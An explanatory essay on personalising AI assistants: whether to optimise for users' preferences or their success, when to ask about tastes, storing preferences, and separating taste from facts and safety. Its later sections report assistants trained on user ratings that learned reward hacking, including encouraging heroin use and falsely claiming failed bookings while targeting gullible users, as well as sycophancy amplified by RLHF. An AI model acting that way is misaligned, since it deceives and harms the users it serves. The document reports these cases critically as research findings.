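Correcting a reversal gives a user more of the answers they would choose. Those answers don't always help them most, so a developer also has to decide whether to aim for the user's approval or their success.

### Preferred plans and helpful plans

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) measured preference and success separately. They had language models write two step-by-step plans for each of 300 questions, half maths problems and half trivia questions that take several searches to answer. Each participant saw both plans for a question and picked the one they expected to help them answer more quickly and accurately. The researchers then gave them one of the two plans at random, regardless of which they had picked. Participants worked through it one step at a time, with a calculator or a search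 tool, and had three minutes to finish.

In all, 126 people made 5,584 comparisons and worked through plans 4,388 times. The researchers recorded whether each person's first answer was right and how long the correct answers took. Simple averages would have favoured plans that happened to go to skilled people. The researchers therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of each task together:

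P(right first time) = sigmoid(d × (skill − difficulty))

Here a task is a question combined with one of its two plans, and d is how sharply the task separates skilled people from unskilled ones. A similar formula covers time. The helpful plan for a question is the one with the lower difficulty, and the preferred plan is the one more people picked. The table shows how often each predictor matched the helpful plan and the preferred plan, with ties counted as half.

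| Predictor | Maths, preferred | Maths, helpful | Trivia, preferred | Trivia, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's preferences | – | 52.0% | – | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 67.3% | 58.7% | 68.7% | 56.3% |
| Skywork | 66.7% | 51.3% | 66.3% | 53.3% |
| QRM | 60.0% | 56.0% | 65.7% | 51.3% |
| GRM | 53.3% | 54.7% | 64.3% | 51.3% |
| InternLM2 | 57.3% | 57.3% | 61.0% | 52.7% |
| ArmoRM | 56.7% | 56.7% | 59.7% | 52.0% |
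| Nemotron | 54.0% | 60.0% | 59.7% | 50.7% |

With 150 questions on each topic, any score between about 42% and 58% is consistent with guessing, so people's preferences did not detectably predict which plan would help. On trivia, all six reward models matched people's preferences better than they matched what helped, but on maths only Skywork and QRM did.

These figures probably understate how well people can judge plans. Only about seven people used each plan, so the researchers must sometimes have labelled the wrong plan as helpful. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, a true agreement rate of 60% would show up as 55%.

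People's accuracy and speed rarely depended on whether they were randomly assigned the plan they had picked. This suggests more directly that they did not know what helped them personally. A personalised reward model that predicted every pick perfectly would therefore not have made these people much more successful, at least on average.

One maths problem gives a basketball player's total points over 15 games and asks how many three-pointers she averaged. Most people picked the plan that started with totals for all 15 games, but 30% of those who used it got the answer right first time, compared with 100% of those who used the plan that started with points per game. Balepur and colleagues suggest that people picked the more familiar method.

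People's preferences were sometimes a better guide to which plans would help than the models' preferences were. People tended to prefer plans with fewer steps, and on trivia those plans did help more. GPT-4o and the reward models tended to favour trivia plans with more steps, the opposite of both what people preferred and what helped them.

### Six ways to respond

When a developer has good evidence that a reward model predicts a user's choices backwards, the possible responses require different amounts of knowledge about that user.

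| Response | What the developer needs to know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Follow explicit instructions | What the user asked for | Many users never state their tastes |
| Ask the user | Which difference to ask about | The question interrupts, and people may misdescribe their tastes |
| Offer two different answers | What people tend to disagree about | The user has more to read, and the answers may be too alike |
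| Adjust the weight on one attribute | Which attribute the user dislikes | The developer may pick the wrong attribute |
| Select less strongly by the shared score | That the score is unreliable for this user | The user loses any benefit of selection |
| Reverse the shared score | That the user opposes everything it rewards | The assistant may pick inaccurate answers |

An assistant should put a user's explicit instructions ahead of its predictions about that user. OpenAI requires this in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, updated in October 2026. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German technology site, reports that preferences a model infers from context must never override explicit instructions from the user or anyone with more authority, such as an app's developer.

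Passing the user's instruction to the reward model may not be enough, since UltraRM barely changed its choices when the prompt included an instruction to reverse them. If a user asks for at most 100 words, the developer can discard longer candidates before the reward model ranks the rest. Even then, a model that rewards length will tend to pick an answer close to the limit.

Offering two answers spares users from describing their tastes. But the two highest-scoring candidates out of 16 will probably share whatever the reward model overvalues, so the assistant should deliberately make the second answer different, for example by making it half as long. This only works if the user can judge the answers by reading them, which participants in the plan study couldn't reliably do.

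A developer who knows that something is wrong, but not what, can reasonably select less strongly. In the earlier best-of-16 example, selection makes answers 0.53 standard deviations worse for a reversed user and 0.71 better for a typical user. If a user has a probability q of being reversed, their expected gain from selection is 0.71 − 1.24q, so turning selection off helps, on average, only when q is above 57%. A developer might still turn it off at a lower probability to avoid making anyone's answers worse.

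Reversing the score is rarely safe, because few people oppose everything that a score rewards. Reversing it for the earlier user, who valued accuracy but disliked length, would have produced short, inaccurate answers.

### When asking is worth the interruption

In the earlier example, a 70% majority usually want detailed answers and a 30% minority usually want short ones. An assistant that gives everyone detailed answers matches 62% of choices overall, but only 20% of the minority's. If it first asks users which kind they usually prefer, and they reply accurately, it matches 80% of choices in both groups.

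Asking therefore raises the share of matches by 18 percentage points. It is worthwhile if users would mind the interruption less than an 18-point drop in their chance of getting the answer they want. Reversed users gain 60 points, while typical users answer a question and gain nothing.

A developer can reduce this waste by asking only when the user's taste is uncertain.

| Probability that the user usually wants short answers | Best default | Matches without asking | Gain from asking |
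|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Detailed | 77% | 3 points |
| 30% | Detailed | 62% | 18 points |
| 50% | Either | 50% | 30 points |
| 70% | Short | 62% | 18 points |
| 95% | Short | 77% | 3 points |

If an interruption is as bad as losing 6 points, the assistant should ask only when the probability that the user's preferences are reversed is between 10% and 90%. If they are almost certainly reversed, it can switch to short answers without asking.

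The calculation assumes that people describe their tastes correctly. If one in ten answers wrongly, an assistant that asks matches 74% of choices, and the gain from asking falls to 12 points. If three in ten answer wrongly, the gain disappears.

Asking a question is much more valuable if the assistant remembers the reply. A question with a 50-point penalty isn't worth asking for one answer, but it is if the assistant uses the reply for the next three answers. A developer would have to measure the actual penalty, for example by checking how often users abandon a conversation after the assistant asks a question.

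### From one correction to a stored preference

Suppose a user called Ines asks how to stop a tap dripping, gets a 400-word answer, and asks for something shorter. The assistant should shorten that answer without storing a lasting preference, because she may be reading on her phone, or the answer may have contained padding that anyone would want removed. KIberblick reports that, under the Model Spec, a model should not treat a request made in one context as a fixed preference unless the user says it is one.

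Her request is still evidence. If the assistant counts it as one choice of a short answer over a detailed one, the probability that Ines usually wants short answers rises from 30% to 63%. A second correction would raise it to 87% and a third to 96%. The gain from asking her goes from 18 points before any correction to 22 after the first, then falls to 8 and 2. The best time to ask is therefore after the first correction. (Three corrections in one conversation about the same tap would count for less than this, because they may all have the same cause.)

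The assistant asks Ines whether she wants short answers from now on or only this time. She says she wants them for jobs around the house but wants full explanations when she asks about her taxes. If the assistant had inferred from her corrections that she generally dislikes long answers, it would have started predicting her preference backwards on tax questions.

The assistant can now store an entry such as "Short answers about household jobs, detailed answers about tax", with a note that Ines said so herself. The note matters because the Model Spec requires a model to distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred. Ines should be able to open the entry, correct it or delete it. If she asks why an answer is so short, the assistant should tell her about the entry. Under the Spec, it should answer such questions fully and accurately. It also must not claim to have deleted something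 unless it knows that it has.

For household questions, the developer then lowers only the weight on length. If Ines later asks for a thorough comparison of boilers, that request takes priority over the stored entry.

A stored preference can keep an assistant from noticing that it is wrong. Once Ines gets only short answers about household jobs, she has no long ones to accept or reject, so the assistant can't learn that her taste has changed. A button that expands the answer could reveal a change without interrupting her. If she starts using it regularly, the assistant can ask her again which length she prefers.

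### Taste, facts and safety

When Ines asks how to replace a ceiling light, the answer should be short, but it must still tell her to switch off the power first, even if she has consistently preferred answers without warnings. Her preferences don't affect whether a wire is live. Her judgment does settle the answer's length and tone, because no outside standard could show that she is wrong about what she likes to read.

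OpenAI makes a similar distinction. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that models should adapt their style to what people prefer but approach questions objectively by default. A user can ask for an answer from a particular perspective, but a model should not assume one based on what it thinks the user wants to hear. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) explains that users and developers can change most of the rules, but OpenAI keeps some firm limits to protect people.

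A user who keeps rejecting a factual answer may also be right. Suppose a pharmacist repeatedly prefers answers that give a lower dose of a drug than the answers the reward model scores highest. The reward model may have learned from people who knew less about the drug. The pharmacist's choices are a good reason to check the dose against a reliable source, and the assistant should change its answer only if the source supports the lower dose.

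Many answers involve both taste and substance. If someone wants reassurance about a symptom, the assistant can answer gently, but it still has to mention when to see a doctor. A developer can first remove candidate answers that fail accuracy and safety checks, then use the user's tastes to choose among the rest. This order also limits the loss of safety that can come with personalisation. It doesn't solve every case, because an answer can mislead by leaving the serious risk until the end, even if every sentence is accurate.

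### Training on each user's ratings

Experiments from 2024 show why it is unsafe for a developer to try to avoid these decisions by training the assistant to maximise each user's ratings. Researchers trained small Llama and Gemma models on conversations with simulated users, and another language model rated each conversation from the user's point of view. Each round of training encouraged behaviour from the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and discouraged behaviour from the lowest-rated sixteenth.

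The assistants learned to earn high ratings by harmful means. A therapy chatbot encouraged users to take heroin, and a booking assistant claimed to have made bookings that had failed. When only 2% of the simulated users were gullible, the assistant learned to behave harmfully toward them and normally with almost everyone else. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing with them when they are wrong) largely missed the problem.

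The researchers also tried having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some cases, but the booking assistant switched from lying about bookings to talking users out of making them. All the users were simulated, so the experiments show what such training can produce, but not how often it would happen with real people. They also show why a high agreement rate can't be the only goal, since these assistants gave gullible users what those users rated highly.

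A milder case occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In a 2026 analysis that Willison also quotes, Anthropic still found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations with Claude about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

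Personalised training is not necessary for this to happen. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed what happens when ordinary raters tend to favour answers that agree with them. In their idealised version of RLHF, training changes the probability of each answer as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The number β measures how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. Suppose a user states a false belief and 30% of the untrained model's answers agree with it. If the reward model scores each agreeing answer 1 higher than each correcting one, training raises the share that agree to 54% with β = 1 and to 76% with β = 2. If only 1% of answers agreed at first, the share would rise to 3% with β = 1 and 7% with β = 2. The same training therefore produces far fewer agreeing answers in a model that rarely agreed with the false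 belief to begin with.

Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N selection. In their experiments, reward models that favoured agreement were common, and the assistants' behaviour shifted in every set-up they tried.

One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the scores of answers that agree with a user's false belief, just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the example, a penalty of 1 would keep the share of these answers at 30%. The penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy that was there before training. The developer also needs a way to recognise false beliefs, because a penalty on all agreement would discourage the assistant from agreeing with users who are right.

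### Deferring to users or protecting them

People who agree that an assistant shouldn't flatter its users can still disagree about what it should do when a user prefers something that seems bad for them. OpenAI argues for deferring to the user on grounds of autonomy. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale.

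Assistants also have a practical reason to defer, since they are not very good at predicting what helps. When GPT-4o judged which plan was helpful, it was right 56% to 59% of the time, only slightly more often than the participants' own preferences were. GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones may do better, but an assistant that overrode people's choices based on such predictions would often make things worse.

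The case for protecting people from their own choices is strongest when they can't see the consequences. The participants who picked the basketball plan with the 30% success rate wanted to answer correctly, so giving them the other plan would have served their own goal without imposing different values on them. But Balepur and colleagues warn that optimising only for what helps people risks paternalism, and that preferences still matter.

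OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values, not just their specific instructions. Under the Spec, instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that criticises both models that pursue immediate approval and any model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In OpenAI's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this possibility and help the user think about it, but it should not act as if the user had already decided against sending it.

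In the basketball problem, an assistant would show people both plans and tell them that most people who used the popular one got the wrong answer. They would then have the information they lacked and could still choose. But an assistant can do this only if someone has measured the outcomes, which is difficult for advice about careers or relationships.

It is less clear what the assistant should do when a user has heard the warning and still wants the worse option. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's position as letting the user go ahead. He also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

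Anthropic's corresponding document is Claude's constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action. An assistant that relies more on character presumably has more freedom to weigh a particular user's long-term interests. This could help someone whose stated preferences work against their own goals, but users also have a harder time predicting when the assistant will question their choices.
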